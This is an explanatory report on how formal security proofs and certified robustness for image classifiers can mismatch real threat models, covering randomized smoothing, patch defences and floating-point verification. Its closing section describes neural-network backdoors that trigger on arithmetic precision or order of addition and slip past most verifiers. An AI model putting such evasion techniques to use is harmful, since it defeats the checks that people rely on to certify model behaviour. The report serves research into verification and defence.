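# Mismatches between formal guarantees and threat models in AI safety

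## What a security proof says and what it assumes

Formal methods use mathematical proof to reason about computer systems. Engineers describe a system mathematically, state a property it ought to have, and prove that the description has that property under stated assumptions. The description is called a model (not to be confused with a trained neural network), and the proved statement is called a formal guarantee. Computer scientists have urged the security field to use such proofs since the 1970s, as Chong, Guttman and colleagues recount in *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016). More recently, researchers have offered formal guarantees for AI systems too. For example, some image classifiers have a certified radius, and no change to an image within that radius can alter the classifier's answer.

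A security guarantee assumes a particular attacker, and the threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows, can observe and can do. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gives the usual definition for internet protocols, in which the threat model identifies the threats that worry the designers and rules others "explicitly out of scope". Its internet attacker can read, remove, change or forge any message on the network, but has not broken into the computers at either end. Rescorla's *SSL and TLS* gives the example of someone who keeps papers in an unbreakable safe, in an office where a spy has planted a video camera. The safe works perfectly, but the spy reads the papers whenever their owner takes them out.

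A security proof can cover only some attackers without being flawed. A mismatch arises when someone claims that the system resists an attacker the proof does not cover. For example, a safe may only stop burglars, but the seller advertises that it keeps the papers inside secret.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers of AI systems by their objectives, their knowledge of the system and their capabilities, such as control over training data, inputs at the time of use, or source code. It also notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so most defences are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work. Szyller (2026) explains in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* that a team that tries and fails to break its own system may have caught some bugs, but it has no bound on what a better attacker could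 do, which is why a proof is appealing.

### The parts of a guarantee

The specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. Sergey (2018) gives the example of a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Its specification might be that, for every program and every input, the translated program produces the same result as the source program. A proof of this covers infinitely many programs, but it doesn't cover how long the translated programs take to run, because the specification doesn't include running time.

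People rarely check such proofs by hand. They use a verifier, a program that examines a model and issues a checkable result called a certificate. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true of the model it examined. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys dozens of machine-checked soundness results for security analyses. Researchers state such results relative to a semantics, a mathematical account of what each step of a program does. If the semantics omits some effect of real hardware, even a sound verifier will not account for it.

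The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but has no proof of its own. NIST's glossary defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* more broadly, as all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. For verified software, the unproved parts matter most, and MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list the usual ones: the operating system underneath, the verification tools, and the specification. Arm's *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017) likewise treats the processor designer's own manuals as something that must be trusted. A proof shows that a model meets its specification, but somebody still has to read the specification and judge whether its requirements are right.

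### The general form of the claim

Put together, these parts give security proofs a common shape:

> For every attacker in class A, the model M of the system satisfies property P, provided assumptions E hold.

A security proof establishes a statement of the form ∀ a ∈ A : E ⇒ (M ∥ a ⊨ P). This means that for every attacker a in the class A, if condition E holds, the model M running alongside a satisfies property P. The proof covers every strategy available to attackers in A, including strategies nobody has thought of yet, but it does not cover attackers outside A. Testing, by comparison, tries only some attacks.

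A real adversary can drop out of this sentence at any of its four letters.

Khakpour, Schwarz and Dam proved in 2013 that programs running in separate address spaces on a model of ARMv7 processors do not leak information to one another. In *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018), Murray and van Oorschot examined what the attacker in that theorem can see. The attacker sees only what the model records, which is registers, memory and a few other pieces of processor state. This attacker cannot, for instance, measure time, so the theorem does not cover an adversary who can.

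The system itself may do things that M leaves out. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* recounts an attack by researchers on a variant of SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, that already had a security proof. The proof's model ignored differences in how real implementations report errors, and those differences leaked small amounts of protected information.

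P can be true but irrelevant to the threat. The compiler specification above covers a program's results, but an attacker may want its secrets. Barthe notes that the classic notion behind compiler correctness does not preserve security properties, so a provably correct compiler can turn a program that protects secrets into one that leaks them.

A security guarantee does not carry over to a deployed system that breaks a condition of the theorem. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) uses the automatic protocol checker ProVerif to prove that a model of UniSUF, a car-update framework, is secure. The model excludes compromised components, which can occur in a real car, and the paper's discussion warns that its assurances "do not automatically transfer to a real-world implementation". This warning does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it makes readers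 less likely to rely on the theorem where it does not apply.

A and M overlap somewhat. An adversary's clock can be described as an ability missing from A, or the passage of time as a behaviour missing from M, and the fix is often the same. Timing is the most common side channel, a route by which information leaks through effects that the model omits. Barthe describes how researchers include it in the model by adding leakage to the semantics. The "constant-time" policy treats every branch as revealing its condition and every memory access as revealing its address; some versions also treat certain arithmetic instructions as revealing the size of their operands. The specification then requires that none of this leakage depend on the secrets. A proof of that property covers an attacker with a clock to the extent that the listed leaks account for what the clock can measure.

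Removing attackers from A, adding conditions to E, or weakening P keeps a true claim true and makes it no harder to prove. If A contains no attackers, the claim is true of every system.

### Deductive proofs and inductive claims

Murray and van Oorschot define a proof as a mechanised, logically sound deductive argument that establishes one or more properties of a formal model of a system. The distinction between deductive and inductive statements is central to their paper. A deductive statement, such as Pythagoras' theorem, concerns abstractions and follows from axioms by rules of logic. An inductive statement, such as "all swans are white", concerns the world; people infer it from observations, and a new observation can overturn it. A proof is deductive, but the claim that a bank's server will resist attack is inductive.

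An attack therefore cannot refute a sound proof. Row-hammer attacks, for example, use activity in one part of a memory chip to change the contents of another. A successful row-hammer attack on a verified system does not disprove the theorem, because in the theorem's model a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The real system is still vulnerable. Herley and van Oorschot, whose paper draws the distinction, write that a proof's assumptions constrain the preconditions of a theorem, "not attackers". They also object to the phrase "provable security", arguing that properties of the real world cannot be proved.

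The word "secure" means different things to the people who write proofs and the people who read about them. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three senses, in which a system withstands the attacks that actually occur over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for an attacker with specified powers. Academics mostly mean the third, while Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts hear the second. Chong and colleagues combine these two senses when they write that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". The mismatches this report covers arise from those modeling assumptions.

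Murray and van Oorschot's best example is a claim about two lines of code. The code checks whether an index i is smaller than the length of an array (a numbered list of values) and copies the value at position i into a variable r only if it is. The processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory divided into sets, and data from each location in main memory can go into only one particular set. The claim is that running the code can change only the cache sets that i, r and the array can occupy.

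In a model where the processor carries out instructions strictly in order, the proof shows that the claim holds in both possible cases. If i is too large, the check fails and the program never accesses the array. Otherwise, the program reads a position inside the array, and that position's cache set is on the permitted list.

The claim is false for many modern processors. To save time, they predict how a check will turn out and begin the work that would follow, then discard the results if the prediction was wrong. This is called speculative execution, and the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, including in sets that correspond to locations beyond the end of the array. The claim had always been false for these chips, but the public learned this only when the Spectre attack was disclosed in January 2018. The proof is still valid for its model, which even included the cache, so the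 model's builders would already have had side channels in mind. But the model relied on the unstated assumption that a processor does only what the program's own order of steps dictates, and that assumption was wrong. People should build better models that include speculation, but as Murray and van Oorschot observe, nothing guarantees that next year's model won't have to include some other exotic processor feature.

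Finding such premises before an attacker does is slow work. The ARMv7 isolation proof relies on a processor model of about 7,000 lines. ARM's manual leaves certain results "UNKNOWN", meaning they may vary over time and between chips, but the model represents every such result by one fixed constant. Murray and van Oorschot think this does little harm to the isolation theorem, because the manual forbids those values from revealing protected information. But the same model would almost certainly let someone prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is absurd for real hardware. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on the property someone wants to prove.

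### Assumptions, and who can make them true

Murray and van Oorschot sort the assumptions behind a proof by who controls them. The defender can enforce only environmental assumptions, which concern configuration and deployment, such as a certain feature being off or a certain device being absent. Attack-model expectations concern the adversary's abilities. Domain hypotheses are beliefs about the rest of the world, such as the belief that hardware behaves as specified. Row-hammer shows that this belief is often false.

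The sorting exposes what they call a moral hazard. When a proof fails because the attacker in the model has some awkward ability, the researcher can either change the system, which takes work, or remove that ability from the threat model, which makes the theorem easier to prove, given its general form. Users notice and complain when an environmental assumption removes a feature, but weakening the attacker takes the researcher no effort and leaves the software looking the same.

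Proofs also change the systems they are about, through edits to the code that make a proof possible and restrictions on deployment that keep its assumptions true. Murray and van Oorschot call these changes side effects. Ideally they would be the same changes that stop real attacks, but they need not be. Some may only slow the system down, and others may introduce a vulnerability that the model cannot represent, as when fixing a memory bug creates a timing leak. Conversely, closing a timing leak does not help a proof that ignores time, so the proof gives developers no reason to do it. It is unknown how much the changes made for proofs overlap in practice with those that stop attacks, and Murray and van Oorschot found little, if any, detailed discussion of the question.

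Murray and van Oorschot use WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, as a practical example. In 2018, Dowling and Paterson published a security proof for a version with one extra message, which they had added so that standard techniques would apply. They acknowledged that the original either could not be proved secure under the standard definition or was vulnerable in one particular setting, and the proof does not show which. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to accept the extra message and give up the single-round exchange that was one of the protocol's attractions. Virgil Gligor uses the term "dangling proof" for a proof about a version that nobody has built, and Murray and van Oorschot suggest extending it to proofs whose assumptions no deployed system meets.

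### What proofs are good for

Proofs are still useful, because every method of gaining assurance rests on assumptions, and those behind a proof are often better. Murray and van Oorschot compare proof with fuzzing, in which testers run a program on many generated inputs and watch for memory errors. The assurance from fuzzing depends on the deployed program never reaching a state that the testers did not reach, which is almost certainly false for any sizeable program. Chong and colleagues add that a proof rules out a whole class of attacks without anyone having to list them. Working on a proof also uncovers flaws. Gavin Lowe used formal methods to find, and help repair, a decades-old design flaw in the Needham-Schroeder authentication protocol.

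A proof helps a reviewer mainly by narrowing the search for flaws to its assumptions. When Gerwin Klein explained the proof of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, to readers outside the field, he listed the proof's assumptions and told them that "this is where you would have to look" to attack seL4. Reviewers no longer had to look for flaws in the 7,500 lines of code that the proof covered.

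There is direct evidence that the advice works. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. Faria (2017), in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected to reading this as an indictment of verification and quoted the study's finding that more than eight months of looking for bugs in the verified protocols had turned up none. All the bugs were where verified parts met something else, whether the specification, the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to the outside world, or the auxiliary tools. Three systems are a small sample, but the errors were all in places that a reader of the general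 form would have searched first.

Examining what a proof says and assumes takes skill and patience. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a person-week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to lecture on it. They compare a proof's list of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, and remark that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to check it.

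## Image classifiers certified against small changes

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a classifier err. Szegedy and colleagues found that an attacker can change a correctly labelled image so slightly that a person typically sees no difference, and still get a different label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace much of the interest in adversarial examples to this finding.

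Early defences held up in their developers' own tests, but attackers kept breaking them. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed to be weaker than reported. Certified classifiers avoid this cycle because the defender computes a radius for each image within which no change can alter the classification, however the attacker searches.

A radius needs a measure of distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a computer treats it as a list of d = 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker's change is another list of that length, δ, and researchers measure its size with an ℓp norm:

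> ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ0 "norm" counts how many values changed. All the images within a given distance of x form a ball around x. In the general form of a security claim, the class of attackers A contains every attacker whose altered image stays inside the ball, and the property P is that the label stays the same.

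### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for a method that works with almost any classifier. It starts from an ordinary classifier f and builds a second one, g. To label an image x, g takes many copies of x, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the commonest label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then g gives the same label to every image within ℓ2 distance r of x, where

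> r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and f gives label A to a share pA of the cloud. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. The defender doesn't know which parts of the cloud get the other label, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. In that case, f gives label A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the shifted cloud, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which matches the formula when pB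 = 1 − pA.

The argument uses no information about f except those probabilities, so it works for networks too large to analyse directly. Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any change larger than r, some classifier with the same pA and pB would switch its label. Without knowing more about f, the defender can therefore certify the ℓ2 ball of radius r and nothing beyond it.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its probability. They set the procedure to return too large a radius at most 0.1% of the time. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding on a computer can produce false certificates. *A Formally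 Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports this problem for another type of certifier.

Of 500 ImageNet pictures, the smoothed classifier correctly labelled 49% with a certified radius of at least 0.5, 37% with a radius of at least 1.0, and 12% with a radius of at least 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which reduces accuracy. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 correctly labelled 67% of unaltered pictures, compared with 44% for the one that did best at radius 3.0.

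Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies images without sampling. It gives every input value a range, such as the original value plus or minus 2/255, and calculates layer by layer the range that each number inside the network could take. If no combination of values in the final ranges could change the label, it issues a certificate, usually for an ℓ∞ ball. The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones, so the method fails to certify many images that are in fact safe. Tighter calculations take longer. On a small network with one hidden layer, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares a fast linear method that certified 12% of inputs, a slower one that certified 52% in about 20 seconds per input, and a third that certified 86% but took five and a half hours per input.

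### What a radius of 0.64 covers

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number of levels from 0 to 255, so a distance of 0.64 corresponds to about 163 levels. The more values an attacker changes, the less each can change within that distance, because equal changes to k values produce a distance √k times the size of each change.

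| Colour values changed | Certified limit on an equal change to each, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 163 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| all 150,528 | 0.4 |

If every value in the image may change, the guarantee covers a change of only about 0.4 of a grey level in each. Stored values can only change by whole levels, so an attacker can move the image outside the certified ball by brightening all of it by one level, which nobody would notice. The classifier may well still give the same label, since the proof assumed the worst arrangement of labels, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

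### Attackers who have no reason to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether real attackers would limit themselves to such small changes. They sorted attackers by what they may submit. The strictest rule allows only changes that a person cannot detect. Looser rules require the attacker to preserve the content of a given image, to submit something that looks unsuspicious, or to include some payload, and the loosest rule allows any input. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter has to preserve the content but can crop it oddly, since viewers won't mind. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can draw the picture from scratch, and a thief unlocking a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

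"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no compelling case of a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes. It also examined a favourite example in the field, the subtly altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway.

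The ℓp norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but is a large change in any ℓp norm. Two pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look very different from each other. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its stated limit of 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. When they dropped the size limit and required only that the digit stay readable, the classifier had 0% robustness.

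A simple test of a defence is the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier gets an ordinary image wrong. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. Cohen and colleagues' most heavily smoothed ImageNet classifier has the largest certified radii but misclassifies 56% of unaltered images.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, added that research on small changes may still be useful basic science with later consequences for security. He and two co-authors had introduced the ℓp version as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the solutions did not seem to carry over.

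### Certificates on attacked images

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, tested attacks that ignore the size limit. They made smooth, natural-looking changes that were large in ℓp norm, aiming for images that got both a wrong label and a certificate. Against randomized smoothing, the less restricted of their two versions succeeded on every test image for which the classifier gave an answer. They also compared the certified radii of attacked and natural images. CIFAR-10, in the table below, is a set of small pictures in ten classes.

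| Images | σ | Mean radius, natural | Mean radius, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper's text describes the attacked images' radii as larger on average. This is true for CIFAR-10, but not for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save computing time, the authors tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

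They also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with CROWN-IBP, a relative of interval bound propagation. Depending on the group of networks, between 33% and 50% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate. In every group this was more than the share of natural images that received the right label with a certificate. (The text gives a success rate of roughly 15% for one of the two size limits, which does not fit the paper's own table.)

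Ghiasi and colleagues point out that each certificate was still technically correct, since the classifier gave every image within the stated radius the same label. The attack broke the assumption that the attacker's change is smaller than that radius. The same paper's introduction describes certified classifiers as offering "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated", which is more than Cohen and colleagues had proved. The mismatch comes from this broader description, which was in circulation within a year of their theorem.

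Later work assumed that attacked images could receive certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the attacked image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues give the fullest account of the problem in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). They argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and that this distance exists for both clean and attacked images. A user therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether an image has been attacked.

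A certificate on an attacked image can still be useful. Suppose an attacker turns a photograph x₀ into x, and the defender, who sees only x, computes a certified radius of 0.64 around it. If the attacker moved the image by less than 0.64, the classifier gives x₀ the same label as x, so the attack did not change the label. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) make this point in defence of certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, and Cullen and colleagues accept it for attackers who are known to stay within the radius. If x has a valid certificate but the wrong label, either the classifier was already wrong about x₀ or the attacker moved the image by at least the radius.

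The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a defender can know the attacker's limit. In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, the limit is an attack-model expectation, and the classifier does not enforce it. Cullen and colleagues say there is no theoretical backing for the heuristic of detecting attacked images by their small radii, which relies on such images tending to lie near a boundary between labels. Ghiasi's results support this criticism, because the pattern appears on ImageNet at the higher noise levels but reverses on CIFAR-10.

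### Empty certificates, other norms and leaked radii

Cullen and colleagues also imagine a classifier that gives the same answer for every image, with a fixed probability of 0.75. No change to an image affects the answer, so every answer is certified, but the classifier is useless. Researchers already guard against this by reporting certified accuracy, which counts only images whose label is both certified and correct. On a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, such a classifier would score 0.1%. Certified accuracy can't be measured on new images once the classifier is in use, because nobody knows their correct labels. Someone who judges deployed classifiers by how many of their answers are certified could therefore prefer this classifier to a useful one.

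A change of norm causes a different problem. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate with radius r in the ℓp norm covers an attacker who works in the ℓq norm only up to

> min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r

where d is the number of values in the image. Going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ means dividing by the square root of d, which is 388 for the colour image above, and this is where the 0.4 of a grey level came from. In the other direction, from ℓ2 to ℓ1, the radius keeps its numerical value of 0.64, but it now limits the total of all changes, which is a much tighter limit. Against an ℓ0 attacker, who may change a few values by any amount, the example certificate gives nothing at all, because turning one value from 0 to 1 is already a change of size 1.

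The paper says that an attacker who can switch norms can "negate" any certificate. Its theorem is weaker, because the converted radius is smaller but never zero, and an image outside it may still keep its label. But "negate" can be fair for stored images, which use whole grey levels, because an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 grey levels contains only the original image. The CROWN-IBP networks above show how far the two norms can differ. Some of their developers' certificates allow every value to change by 8 grey levels. In a 224 by 224 colour image, such a change can have an ℓ2 size of 12, about 19 times the ℓ2 radius in the example.

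The paper's last objection is that certificates help attackers, who can skip searching within the certified radius. The evidence comes from an earlier paper by some of the same authors, *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which compared an attack that used the certificates with established attacks that did not. The certificate-based attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, its median change was 1.14, against 2.05 for the best-known rival, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, against 82% for the rival.

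Cullen and colleagues stress that every one of these successes lay outside the certified radius, so no certificate was violated. On CIFAR-10 at that noise level, the successful changes were typically 56% larger than the radius, and on ImageNet 127% larger, which suggests that the certificates are conservative. They advise developers to keep certificates secret, along with the class probabilities from which anyone who knows σ can recompute them. They did not test how well this works, and it would do little against someone who has a copy of the model and can calculate the radii privately. Knowing the certificates helps an attacker find a smaller change, which matters to an attacker who fears detection but hardly at all to Gilmer's spammer.

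The 2025 paper answers two objections to its position. The first is that any improvement from a certificate makes a model safer, even if gaps remain. The authors agree, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other protections, leaving those users with what the paper calls security theatre. The second objection is that certification is still a research tool for specialists, who know its limits, so clear communication can wait until products exist. The authors answer that people without that background will increasingly rely on these systems and may overestimate them. Both answers are predictions about how people will behave, which the authors support by pointing to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies have sometimes used as advertising.

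### The case for a limited guarantee

Mangal and colleagues defend certification for what it guarantees across a whole set of images. They assume that images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that changing such an image by up to ε never changes its true label. A classifier's accuracy against any attacker limited to changes of size ε is then at least the share of clean images that it labels correctly with a certificate of radius ε. Applied to Cohen's result, this means that no attacker restricted to ℓ2 changes below 0.5 can push the classifier's accuracy much below 49% on similar images, allowing for sampling error. Like any such proof, this one also covers attack methods not yet invented.

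They treat resistance to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement. If meaningless specks change a network's answer, the network is relying on something other than what the picture shows, and it would be odd to trust it against stronger attackers. They also cite findings that training for ℓp robustness helps against other kinds of change, whereas Gilmer and colleagues had cited evidence that it does not. These findings describe how trained networks behaved, so even the favourable ones do not extend the certificate to other kinds of change.

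The certificate's value therefore depends on whether something outside the classifier limits the attacker. Cullen and colleagues go too far when they write that the only reliable information comes from the absence of a certificate, because a certificate is also reliable wherever such a limit exists. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences and keep deploying models that adversarial examples can fool.

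### Patches, rotations and changes of meaning

If ℓp balls leave out realistic attackers, one remedy is to certify against other changes. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for similarity of meaning in general. A defender would need a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing, and if a second neural network makes that judgement, an attacker can try to fool both networks at once. Narrower kinds of change are easier to define. (Text needs its own definitions, since nobody can alter a word by a fraction of a grey level.)

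Certificates against patches assume an attacker similar to Gilmer's stop-sign vandal. This attacker may change the pixels inside one small square in any way, as with a sticker, but no others. PatchCleanser, a widely used defence, covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that any permitted patch fits entirely under at least one of them. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence provably recovers that label from any patched version. This works because one of the masks hides the whole patch, leaving an image identical to the clean one under the same mask. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to classifiers that give an image several labels.

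A defense that certifies many ImageNet images may certify few traffic signs, where stickers matter most. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs, because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Training on masked signs raised the figure for the best-known network they tested from 4.8% to 60.0%. The theorem stayed the same, but more signs met its condition.

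These certificates also assume a clean image, which a defender may not have in deployment. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the earlier masking methods, a patched image can never be certified once the patch has fooled the underlying classifier. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the masked copies disagree with the unmasked image and the check fails. The defence may still recover the right label, but the user has no proof that it is right. In Ghiasi's result, by contrast, attacked images carried certificates for wrong labels.

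MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks and treats clean and patched images differently. It correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the patched ImageNet images on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the underlying classifier, while the leading earlier method did so for none. But it certifies fewer clean images, 57.8% compared with 63.5% for the earlier method. Zhou and colleagues state the assumption that every input is either clean or a clean image with one patch of limited size. They leave larger and more numerous patches to future work, and report that neither of the two methods they compared MRCert with could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

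Rotation is also simple to specify, because a single angle describes it. A rotated picture may be far from the original in every ℓp norm, but a defender can limit the angle instead of the pixels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators. It certifies classifiers against small changes to the numbers from which a generator builds a picture, and separately against flips in a list of concepts that the picture contains. This covers an attacker who alters images in ways the generator can express, but someone who edits a photograph directly can also make changes that the generator cannot express.

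*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) shapes the noise in randomized smoothing to match the differences between similar images in the data, which stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid extends far in directions where real images vary, such as a slightly larger or smaller lesion in an X-ray, and only a short way in others. The paper explicitly gives up adversarial changes as its goal in favour of natural ones, so a hospital could not cite it as protection against tampering.

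The word "guaranteed" also appears where there is no proof. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests software that estimates position and orientation from images, using attacks that rotate the image and change its contrast. It declares a "guaranteed robustness zone" where the attacks failed within physically plausible rotations. The zone may well be safe, but the only evidence is that the search found no successful attack there.

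## Networks verified on paper and run on real hardware

Most certifiers treat a neural network as a function over the real numbers, calculated without rounding. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. In the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default, a number has 24 significant binary digits. The format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but it can represent only every second whole number just above that.

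Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Over the real numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1. A computer working from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1. In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1, but larger numbers cause the same problem.

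A neural network mostly computes long sums, because each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the computer handles at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) also split each sum among many parallel threads. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that even repeated runs on the same GPU can give slightly different outputs. One file of weights therefore yields many slightly different functions, depending on where it runs, and none of them is necessarily the function in the proof.

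A property that holds for a network over the real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks apply to the output of each neuron. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger.

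### Certificates for the wrong function

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output computed over the real numbers, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

Many verifiers calculate with ranges, as interval bound propagation does. To account for rounding, they use interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the exact result. Suppose a verifier adds 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 in that order. No step needs rounding, so the range is the single number 16,777,218. A computer that starts with the large number and adds 1 twice rounds back to 16,777,216 each time. The verifier's correctly computed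 range therefore does not contain the computer's answer.

Higher precision doesn't help unless the deployed network also runs at that precision. Otherwise, it only brings the verifier's range closer to the exact answer, which the deployed computer does not produce. Choosing a cautious order of addition doesn't work either. Szász et al. give counterexamples for adding the largest numbers first, and they suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard, so no known method would be fast in every case. Interval arithmetic does cover the deployed output if the verifier uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network.

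One test of real verifiers used a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, trained to resist input changes of up to 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The classifier was given backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let someone change a model's answers. Most backdoors respond to something in the input, but these responded to the numerical precision or the order of addition on the system running the network. An active backdoor cut the network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

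The team tested the backdoors that responded to order in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of them.

| What the backdoor responds to | Where it was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
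|---|---|---|
| Precision | at the chosen precision (32 or 64 bits) | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

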